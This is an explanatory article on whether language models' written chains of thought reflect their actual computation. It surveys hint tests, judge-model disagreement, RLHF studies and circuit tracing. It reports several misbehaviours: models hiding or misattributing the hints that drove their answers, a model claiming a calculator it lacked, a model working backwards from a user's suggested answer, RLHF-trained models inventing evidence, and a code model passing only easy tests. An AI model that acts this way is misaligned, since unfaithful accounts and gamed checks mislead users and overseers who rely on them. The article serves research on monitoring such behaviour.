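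The wording of a remark in a chain of thought can reveal little about its effect on the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model continue many times from each point in its own chain of thought and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In a competition geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark did not change how often it reached that answer. The second led the model to find a sign error in the position of one point, and the rate rose from about 52% to 94%. The second remark was slightly more specific, but a reader could not tell from it that the check would succeed.

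### Why a post-hoc account persuades

When a person writes "so" or "therefore", we assume that the writer had a connection in mind, and we fill it in ourselves. *State over Tokens* has an example in which nobody would do this. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each one depends on all those before it:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

A program that has printed the first five Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14) can use them to calculate the sixth, because 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. The calculation depends on the printed numbers, but they don't show how the program got 42. A reader trying to work out the rule might notice that, from the second 1 onwards, each number is three times the previous one minus one. That rule fits up to 14 but then gives 41 instead of 42.

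Readers of a chain of thought also have to guess the rule that connects one line to the next. Because the lines are in English, readers do this so easily that they don't notice they are guessing. If a line reads "3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so write 9", a reader who learned to carry digits at school will fill in the rest of the procedure, whether or not the model used it.

Coherent text is weak evidence that the reasoning is real. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on school maths problems for which a program can check every step. When a tenth of the tokens in some sentences of the training text were shuffled, the models' answers stayed nearly as accurate, but none of the chains they wrote passed the check. The paper also found that models can pick up coherence, and a habit of avoiding unnecessary steps, from their training text without working them out. It does not measure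 whether any chain matched the model's computation.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied what people learn from different kinds of account. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong. There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers, and the other four also saw some text. For two of those four, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the text after R1 had answered.

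| Text shown with the answer | Said it helped them see how the AI got its answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's chain of thought | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that chain | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| V3's argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| V3's arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

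When participants rated how well they understood how the AI got its answer, they gave the highest ratings to an argument that had played no part in producing it and the lowest to R1's own chain of thought, which came before the answer.

In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw the chain of thought accepted more correct answers and about the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought, like post-hoc arguments, make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Acceptance of wrong answers was about four points higher among participants who saw V3's argument for the answer, and lower among those who saw two-sided arguments. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven points, and both differences could be chance.

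Trust and satisfaction were closely linked in the ratings. Participants who found R1's chain helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for those who did not. Some may have decided on the answer first and then rated the chain to match. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

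### People's accounts of their own choices

People also confidently give wrong explanations of their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

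Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour were very similar to the guesses of outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about what would cause it, which an outsider can do just as well.

In research on choice blindness, people explain choices they never made. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for the choice, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. These explanations were about as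 detailed and confident as those for real choices, so someone reading only the explanations would have had trouble telling which choices were real.

The stocking experiment is much like a hint test. Turpin and colleagues made models favour an option because of its position in the list, and the models' explanations didn't mention position either. Nisbett and Wilson's account of where people's explanations come from may also apply to models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was that it carried digits, which is what an outsider would guess about anyone doing addition. Human writing contains many explanations like this, so a model trained on it could produce one without any access to its own computation.

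The comparison works best for explanations that a model writes after its answer, because the shoppers had already chosen when they gave their reasons. A chain of thought written before the answer can still change it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's reports can be correct, particularly when the real cause is one anybody would think of. Their experiments are a good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof of how a model reached its answer, but we can't use them to estimate how often a model's explanations are false.

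### Training on human approval

Developers often train models on people's judgements, which may favour convincing text over true text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on two models with about 7 billion parameters, which are tiny and old by current standards. One model answered two-option questions about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

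For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and one on judgements of argued answers. Evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with the first and 6.0 with the second, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Their approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the first and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the second. With the second, their overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

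Wen and colleagues found that the trained model selected evidence from the passage or invented it, and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. Evaluators had three minutes, far too little for most people to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Readers with more time would probably catch more of the invented evidence.

The programming result was similar. Approval rose 14.3 points, and approval of wrong programs rose 18.3 points. In this experiment, the reward only imitated human judgement. Evaluators in a pilot study had tested programs with a few simple inputs, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

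These experiments measure whether answers are correct, not whether the arguments are faithful, but they matter for stated reasoning because they show what training for human approval can reward. The pressure to win approval probably affects mainly the text that raters see. *State over Tokens* notes that some reasoning models learn only from whether their final answer is right, so the chain of thought can take any form that helps. Final responses and explanations written for users are more exposed to the pressure that Wen and colleagues studied. Palod and colleagues suspect that this pressure explains why people liked DeepSeek V3's arguments so much, but they did not test the idea.

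### Do human labels track unfaithfulness or error?

Some researchers use human judgements of faithfulness as the correct answers when they test automatic detectors. The best-known collection is in *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It contains more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two specialists in language-model reasoning judged whether each chain reflected the model's internal reasoning, using only the question, the chain and the answer.

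Shen and colleagues define a detector as a function

f : (question, chain of thought) → {faithful, unfaithful}.

The function f does not take the model's internal reasoning as an input, so it has to give machines A and B the same label. The annotators could not see that reasoning either. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe it directly, and they assume that unfaithful reasoning often leaves traces in the text.

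The most common sign they list is a skipped step, which accounts for about a quarter of the unfaithful cases. But a skipped step shows only that the written reasoning is incomplete. If the model also skipped that step in its computation, the text is an accurate report. Invented reasoning can also have no gaps, as machine B's does.

One published example shows how uncertain these judgements can be. A model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and correctly concluded that it did not originally stand for anything. The annotators labelled the chain unfaithful because they thought it reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the question was whether the word began as an abbreviation, so the conclusion fits the earlier steps, and even a real contradiction would not show what the model had computed.

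After the two annotators had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, they agreed closely. Cohen's kappa was between 81.0 and 97.2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Because it was calculated after these steps, it doesn't show how often two independent readers would agree.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared the labels in the released data with whether each answer was right. Its counts differ from the original paper's, but the results are in the same direction.

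| | Original paper | Released data |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled chains | 1,183 | 1,303 |
| Chains labelled unfaithful | 389 | 340 |
| Share of those with a wrong answer | 52% | 69% |
| Wrong answers whose chain is labelled unfaithful | 52% | 45% |
| Correct answers whose chain is labelled unfaithful | 23% | 14% |

Models may misdescribe their reasoning more often when they are wrong, since a model that lacks a fact may guess and invent a justification. But the annotators could also have been reacting to the errors. They were instructed to ignore whether the answer was correct, but a wrong answer usually comes with a false statement or a bad inference, and these look much like the signs on their list. A post-hoc account of a correct answer often contains no mistake to notice. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the annotators probably knew which answers were right.

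To see how much this matters, imagine a detector that flags every wrong answer and ignores the reasoning. In the released data it would flag 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful and 29% of those labelled faithful. Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfaithful chain gets a higher score than a random faithful one, with ties counting as half. For this detector it is

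(1 + 0.69 − 0.29) / 2 = 0.70.

Angdembay and colleagues report 0.703 for wrongness alone. They compared it with a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and with a test that measures how much the probability of the answer changes when a step is removed. Only some of the chains had step-removal scores.

| Detector | All chains | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
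| Flag every wrong answer | 0.703 | – | – |
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

The judge model matched the annotators' labels better than wrongness alone did, and it stayed above chance among wrong answers, so the labels reflect more than whether the answer was wrong. But the judge had the same text as the annotators, so it could match their labels by detecting the same gaps and contradictions, regardless of what happened inside the model that produced the chain. Shen and colleagues also found that judge models agreed with the labels best overall, but their judge's instructions repeated much of the annotators' definition of unfaithfulness.

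Step removal did worse than chance because it tended to give higher faithfulness ratings to chains that the annotators had called unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can redo a missing step, so a rationalisation that depends on every step looks more faithful. This is a sensible criticism of the test, but a disagreement between the test and the annotators is not enough on its own to show which was wrong about a particular chain.

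To get labels that don't depend on annotators, Angdembay and colleagues ran a hint test on problems a model had got wrong, using hints towards the correct answer, and kept the chains that didn't mention the hint. In one of these, Llama-3.1-8B cleanly derives the hinted option, and the text reads like any other correct solution. The model might even have solved the problem without relying on the hint, since it solved 59% of such problems when the researchers tried them again without one.

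## Are AI judges better at recognising faithful reasoning?

Studies of stated reasoning often produce far more text than people can read, so researchers usually give the grading to a judge, an ordinary language model that receives instructions and some text to grade. *Lie to Me*, the hint-test study of open models, prints the judge's instructions in full. They include the kind of hint, the option the hint favoured and the chain of thought, but not the question. They also state that the tested model changed its answer to match the hint. The judge therefore only has to answer YES or NO to whether the chain of thought shows that the hint was a reason for the answer.

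Like a human reader, an AI judge can't see the tested model's activations, and it may not see the whole chain either. *Lie to Me* cut each chain to 4,000 characters for some judges and 8,000 for another. At about four characters per token, 4,000 characters is roughly 1,000 tokens. The median chain from OLMo-3-7B-Think, one of the models, had 3,818 tokens. A judge would miss any acknowledgement in the part that was cut.

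AI judges can be accurate when they only have to assess the text. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) compared the judge Qwen3-32B with eight human annotators on whether a model's final answer was consistent with its chain of thought. The judge found an inconsistency in 167 of the 175 cases where most of the annotators did. The paper calls this consistency faithfulness, but an explanation constructed after the model has reached its answer can also be fully consistent with that answer.

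### Three rates for the same chains

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, reused the data from *Lie to Me* to see how much a faithfulness rate depends on the grader. The data contain 10,276 cases in which one of 12 models switched to the answer that a hint suggested. Young graded them all in three ways:

- **Pattern matching** searches the chain for phrases such as "Stanford professor" and counts any match as an acknowledgement.
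- **The pipeline** starts with pattern matching, then has three judge models vote on the chains that contain no match.
- **Claude Sonnet 4** judges every chain by itself.

The overall rate was 74.4% with pattern matching, 82.6% with the pipeline and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. The 74.4% figure is doubtful because the rates Young lists for each kind of hint imply about 82%. The other two figures agree with the published counts.

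The choice of grader also changed which models looked most faithful:

| Model | Pipeline | Rank | Claude Sonnet 4 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 1 | 68.3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 2 | 89.9% | 1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 9 | 81.0% | 3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 12 | 39.7% | 12 |

*Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable, which is true of the bottom of the list but not of Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B. The rank correlation between the two graders' rankings is 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). Twelve models are too few to show how closely the rankings agree in general.

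### How little the graders agreed

The graders disagreed most about sycophancy hints, which said that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Young's counts for the 2,034 cases are:

| | Sonnet: acknowledged | Sonnet: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: acknowledged | 1,095 | 883 |
| Pipeline: not acknowledged | 2 | 54 |

The two graders gave the same verdict in 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 cases, so the observed agreement is

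p_o = 1,149 / 2,034 = 0.565.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The pipeline credited 1,978 chains, or 97.2%, and Sonnet credited 1,097, or 53.9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both say yes in 0.972 × 0.539 of cases and both say no in 0.028 × 0.461, so the expected agreement is

p_e = 0.524 + 0.013 = 0.537.

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved:

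κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06.

The graders agreed on more than half of the chains, but they would have agreed on nearly as many if the pipeline's verdicts had been random in the same proportions. Agreement was further above chance for hints about what the grading system expected, with a kappa of 0.42.

The disagreement was also almost entirely in one direction. The pipeline credited 883 chains that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet credited only two that the pipeline rejected. Random mistakes by two graders with the same standard would not usually be so one-sided.

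### A mention or a reason?

Young traces the disagreement to the graders' different criteria. In one typical chain, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then that its own careful analysis also led to B. Pattern matching passes the chain because it mentions the professor. Sonnet fails it because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer and the professor's suggestion as incidental.

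The pipeline's three judges had the same instructions as Sonnet, but they never received a chain that contained one of the phrases. Most of the disagreement about the professor hint is therefore between a word search and a judge model. The study doesn't show how often two judge models would disagree if both read every chain.

If the hint caused the switch to B, a chain of thought that attributes the answer to the model's own analysis is inaccurate, even though it mentions the professor. Sonnet's criterion is closer to faithfulness in such a case. The mention might still be enough for someone monitoring the model, since they would learn about the professor from it. But *Lie to Me* ran each question only once without a hint and counted every switch to the hinted answer, without correcting for chance. Some of the models may have reached B independently.

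The criterion also affects which hints models seem to hide:

| What the hint said | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

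*Lie to Me* concludes from Sonnet's figures that models are least open about social pressure, perhaps because admitting deference conflicts with their training to reason independently. In the pipeline's figures, however, the professor hint is the one models acknowledge most often. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often claimed to have checked the answer themselves.

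Metadata is the exception, as Sonnet's judgements there were more lenient than the pipeline's. Young gives the example of a chain containing the claim that D seems most consistent with "the expected format". Sonnet classified this as an indirect reference to the metadata. That may be right, but the phrase could also mean the format of a multiple-choice answer.

*Lie to Me* also used a keyword search to compare chains of thought with final responses. It found references to the hint in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of responses, and interpreted the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. But the prompt told the models to think step by step and then give the final answer as a single letter, so a model that followed this instruction could not mention a hint in its response.

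### What the 39% figure covers

Young's introduction gives three rates for DeepSeek-R1: 39% from Chen and colleagues, 94.8% from the pipeline and 74.8% from Sonnet. It describes the 39% as the rate for sycophantic hints. But *Lie to Me* and *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the earlier study, both describe that figure as covering six kinds of hint on two question sets, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

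Young's rates for DeepSeek-R1 cover five kinds of hint, but not visual patterns. *Lie to Me* also worded its hints more explicitly. It told models that they should use the answer from unauthorised access, whereas Chen and colleagues left them free to ignore it. A model has less reason to leave a hint out of its stated reasoning when it was told to use it. The two studies may also have used different versions of DeepSeek-R1.

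The hints and the judge both changed between the 39% and 74.8% results, and the model possibly did too. Only the 20-point gap between 74.8% and 94.8% comes from the grading method alone, because both figures describe the same chains of thought. On the professor hint alone, Sonnet's grading gave DeepSeek-R1 a faithfulness rate of 62.1%.

### Finding errors in the logic

Judges also make mistakes on tests where the correct verdict is known. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 competition maths solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. They had a language model rewrite one step in each so that it no longer followed, for instance by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". They then tested three judges from 2025, which are well behind current models.

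In one task, the judge received the solution up to the altered step and had to classify whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In the other, it received the whole solution and had to find the faulty step. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: caught the error | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
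| Single step: flagged a correct step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: reported an error in an altered solution | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: identified the altered step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: reported an error in a correct solution | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

The judges were much better at detecting that a solution contained an error than at locating it. When they chose the wrong step, they tended to pick one before the error. Their detection rates are high partly because they also report errors in many correct solutions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions contain an error. At the rates in the table, o4-mini would flag about 94 of those 100, but also about 364 of the 900 correct ones, so roughly four in five of the solutions it flagged would be correct.

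Mittal and Arike also tested whether judges notice missing reasoning. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked for a completeness score from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the judges' average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3. The reference score was 2.17, but it came from GPT-4.1, which was shown the deleted steps, rather than from people. Mittal and Arike think the judges assume that reasoning is complete if it reads coherently. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that the reasoning accompanying an agent's actions can also sway a judge, even when the actions are identical.

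Mittal and Arike's benchmark tests the logic of the text, not whether the text matches a computation, although they call both properties faithfulness. They draw this distinction when they compare their work with Shen and colleagues'. No model used the altered steps to reach an answer, so there is no computation for those steps to describe. A judge with a perfect score on the benchmark would approve the steps that machine B prints for 36 + 59, because they are valid and complete, but would reject an accurate report of a miscalculation.

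### When the judge has to detect the influence

A more direct test is to give the judge a chain of thought and ask whether a hint changed the answer. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, includes this test among nine tasks designed to be hard for anyone who only reads the text. Leading models with carefully tuned instructions often did no better than chance, and neither did human reviewers.

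Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe the tasks in a longer forum post. Two are relevant to faithfulness because they involve determining whether a user's opinion or a professor's hint influenced the answer. Most of the tasks don't concern faithfulness. One, for example, is to predict whether a model will stop thinking within the next 100 tokens.

For the professor hint, Ivanova and colleagues ran each question 50 times with the hint and 50 times without. If the hint made the suggested answer much more common, they labelled the runs that gave that answer as hint-following. If it made almost no difference, they labelled runs that gave the model's usual answer as independent. A judge then had to classify a single run from its chain of thought.

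Ivanova and colleagues made the hint always point to the correct answer. In an earlier version of the task, it could point to a wrong one, and judges reached an AUROC above 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those judges could often succeed just by checking whether the answer was right, and the new task removed this problem. The same problem makes human labels of unfaithfulness hard to interpret.

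They compared the judge, GPT-5.2, with two kinds of classifier they had trained on labelled examples. One counts words in the chain of thought, and the other, a probe, reads the model's activations. The scores below use Guan and colleagues' measure of monitorability, on which random guessing gets 0.25, and are adjusted for runs that would have given the hinted answer anyway.

| Method | Questions like those in training | Questions about everyday physical tasks |
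|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 did best on the familiar questions but lost much of its advantage on the new ones. Only 20 questions were about physical tasks, so the methods might rank differently on another set.

The other task used moral dilemmas in which the user first gave an opinion. The best judge scored 0.825, but both judges and probes fell to chance on questions about whether a comment was sarcastic. Ivanova and colleagues attribute much of the drop to their cut-off scores, which they had set on the dilemmas and which didn't suit the new questions. They also found that a measure of how undecided the model was, which didn't use the chain's content, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm questions. A method could therefore do well at this task by detecting indecision instead of deference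 to the user.

No method was best on all nine tasks. Probes or word counts beat the judges on six, while the judges were better at recognising chains that were unusually long for their question. The ICML paper also combined all the methods, and the combination beat the human reviewers on six of the seven tasks where the two were compared.

The judges did worst at predicting when a model would stop thinking. Half of the samples came from just before the model stopped, but GPT-5.2 predicted a stop for at least 93% of all samples when its examples or cut-off scores came from other kinds of question. A classifier that used only word counts from the text did far better, so the text must have contained useful information that GPT-5.2 missed. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5.2, because the classifier had learned from thousands of examples.

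These low scores come from deliberately difficult cases. *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails*, an earlier, five-task version of the project, acknowledges that having a language model read the text is often enough for simple detection tasks.

### What better judges could fix

Researchers can remove much of the confusion in Young's results by stating exactly what their judge counts. *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis* does this by recording separately whether a chain refers to the injected content and whether that content turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Young recommends publishing the judge's full instructions and applying at least two grading methods to the same data. This need not be expensive, since judging all 10,276 chains with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $48.99.

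Researchers can also correct for a judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Let t be the share of real acknowledgements that the judge credits, f the share of other chains that it wrongly credits, and o the rate it reports. The true rate is then

r = (o − f) / (t − f).

If t is 95% and f is 11%, for example, a reported rate of 25% corresponds to a true rate of about 17%. To estimate t and f, people have to grade a sample of the chains correctly. They can grade whether a chain mentions a hint, because the answer is in the text, but they can't tell by reading a chain whether it matches the computation.

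There is also a limit to what any judge can learn from the text. Suppose faithful and unfaithful chains are equally common, and let F and U be the probability distributions of the texts in each group. The highest accuracy that any judge can reach is

½ + ½ × TV(F, U),

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Machines A and B print the same text, so for them the distance is 0 and the best possible judge is right half the time. A more capable judge can get closer to the limit, and the success of simple word counts suggests that GPT-5.2 was some way below it on at least one task. But no improvement in the judge raises the limit itself.

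Giving the judge more runs to read can raise its accuracy. With 50 runs that include a hint and 50 that don't, a judge could easily tell whether the hint affected the answers, but so could anyone who counted the answers without reading the reasoning.

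## What has looking inside models shown about their stated reasoning?

No judge can tell machines A and B apart by reading the steps they print for 36 + 59, but someone who opened the machines could check whether the printed digits fed into the answer. Opening a language model reveals only long lists of numbers, so researchers need tools to interpret them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a tool called circuit tracing to compare what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about several answers with parts of the computation that produced them. The model dates from October 2024 and is far behind current ones, but few other studies have compared a particular piece of stated reasoning with the model's computation in this much detail.

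### How circuit tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues found single neurons hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute with 30 million features to replace the model's feedforward steps. A feature is a unit that stays inactive on most text and often responds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

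For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the possible next tokens. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is how active s is, and w(s → t) is how much each unit of that activity adds to t. The researchers drop the weak arrows and group related features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute, which only approximates the model, so the researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis. They test it by changing the activity of some features in the original model and observing the output. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento.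 The model had therefore used Texas as a step, although it wrote only the name of the city.

### A sum without carrying

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed two routes running side by side:

```
about 36 + about 60    ──►  sum is near 92   ──┐

├──►  95
ends in 6 + ends in 9  ──►  sum ends in 5    ──┘
```

One route estimates that the answer is about 92, and the other finds that its last digit is 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

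The model's stated method, adding digit by digit and carrying the 1, is partly right. The model has something like a memorised table for adding single digits, and it used the entry for 6 and 9. But the graph contains no carrying step, and the tens digit came from the estimate.

The paper's intervention on the table entry used a different prompt, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model has to predict the year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the "6 and 9" entry with the one for "9 and 9" changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the entry supplies the last digit, but it doesn't rule out a carrying step that the tracing missed.

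Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes that did not have to agree.

In another case, however, an explanation the model wrote after answering named a real cause of its answer. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances, then explained that her condition suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented.

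### A real calculation, an invented one and one worked backwards

Those explanations came after the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three calculations that the model wrote on the way to an answer.

| Task | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| Find √0.64 | The correct root | The model took the square root of 64 |
| Find cos(23423) | A value it claimed to have got from a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
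| Find cos(23423), after the user suggests a final answer of 4 | 0.8 | The model divided 4 by 5 |

In the last case, the model was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so it needed 0.8 to get the user's 4. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, and a reader without a calculator would have no reason to doubt 0.8.

The evidence for the three cases differs in strength. For the backwards calculation, the researchers suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, so those features helped produce that answer. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the model's working on the cosine problem consistently ended at the user's suggestion, while on the square-root problem the model always found the right root.

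Lindsey and colleagues report no such test for the calculator claim. The claim is certainly false, because the model had no calculator. It is less clear whether the number was a pure guess, since the tracing may have missed some computation. They mention that the model might have favoured digits that are common in cosines.

Varying the suggested answer is a behavioural test, like a hint test, and would have exposed the backwards reasoning without any tracing. A tester who saw that the written cosine was always one fifth of the suggested answer could even have worked out that the model divided the suggestion by five. The graph showed this division from a single prompt, and the interventions confirmed it. The graph did not show why the model used the suggestion, because the method copies the model's attention weights without explaining them.

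Lindsey and colleagues chose these prompts with a good idea of what they would find, and they got useful insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases therefore show that real, invented and backwards calculations all occur, but not how common each is.

### Do direct and reasoned answers use the same concepts?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for a measure that applies to whole sets of questions. They tested five open models, each with up to 9 billion parameters, on four question sets. Each model answered every question twice, once immediately and once after writing a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues then compared the activations at the point where the model gave its answer.

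They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. For a list r, it computes

a = σ(W₁r + b₁) and r̂ = W₂a + b₂,

where σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training chooses the weights so that r̂ stays close to r. Each entry of a is a feature, which Wang and colleagues treat as a concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, a list of 4,096 activations becomes about 18 active features.

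Let a and a′ be the feature lists for the direct and the reasoned answer, and let S and S′ be the sets of features active in each. Wang and colleagues measure overlap in three ways:

- Cosine similarity = (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖)
- Jaccard similarity = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|
- Recall = (total of a′ over the features in S) / (total of a over the features in S)

If the direct answer activates features 1 to 4 and the reasoned answer activates features 3 to 5, they share two of the five features, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.4. Cosine similarity and recall also depend on how active each feature is. For Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, the averages were 0.91 for cosine similarity, 0.61 for Jaccard and 0.86 for recall.

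Overlap doesn't show that the shared features matter to the answer. To test that, Wang and colleagues used ablation. They subtracted the shared features' contribution from the activations behind the direct answer:

r* = r − W₂(a ⊙ m),

where m is 1 for shared features and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Their main measure is the resulting drop in the probability of the model's answer y:

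Δp = P(y | r) − P(y | r*).

They call a chain more faithful the larger this drop is.

Removing almost anything from a model might disturb its answer, so they also removed other features for comparison. These are the average drops on ARC-Easy:

| Features removed | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shared features | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| As many, active in only one of the two answers | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
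| As many, active only in the direct answer | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Active only in the direct answer, matched for total size | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| As many, chosen as the most active in the direct answer | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

The shared features clearly mattered more than the others, although in Llama-3.1-8B a random set of features from the direct answer had more than half their effect. Removing the most active features did about as much damage as removing the shared ones, so the shared features might matter mainly because they are strong. But the comparison matched for size suggests that strength is not the whole explanation.

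Patching adds activity to a model instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied features from a run with reasoning into a run without it, to see whether the answer became more probable. Wang and colleagues themselves emptied the list of activations and put back only the shared features. On average, this restored all of the answer's lost probability, while putting back an equal number of random features restored 45% of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, random features restored more than 90%, so the test provides little evidence about that model.

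### Overlap is a poor guide to influence

Measuring overlap is easier than ablating features, so it would be convenient if high overlap predicted a large Δp. Wang and colleagues split the examples for each model and question set at the median of both measures. By construction, half of all examples have an above-median Δp. Among those with above-median cosine similarity, the share was 54%. The ratio of the two shares is called the lift:

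lift = 0.54 / 0.50 = 1.08.

A lift of 1 would mean that overlap carries no information about Δp. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the lift ranged from 0.94 to about 1.2. So two answers can involve much the same concepts even when those concepts have little effect on the result.

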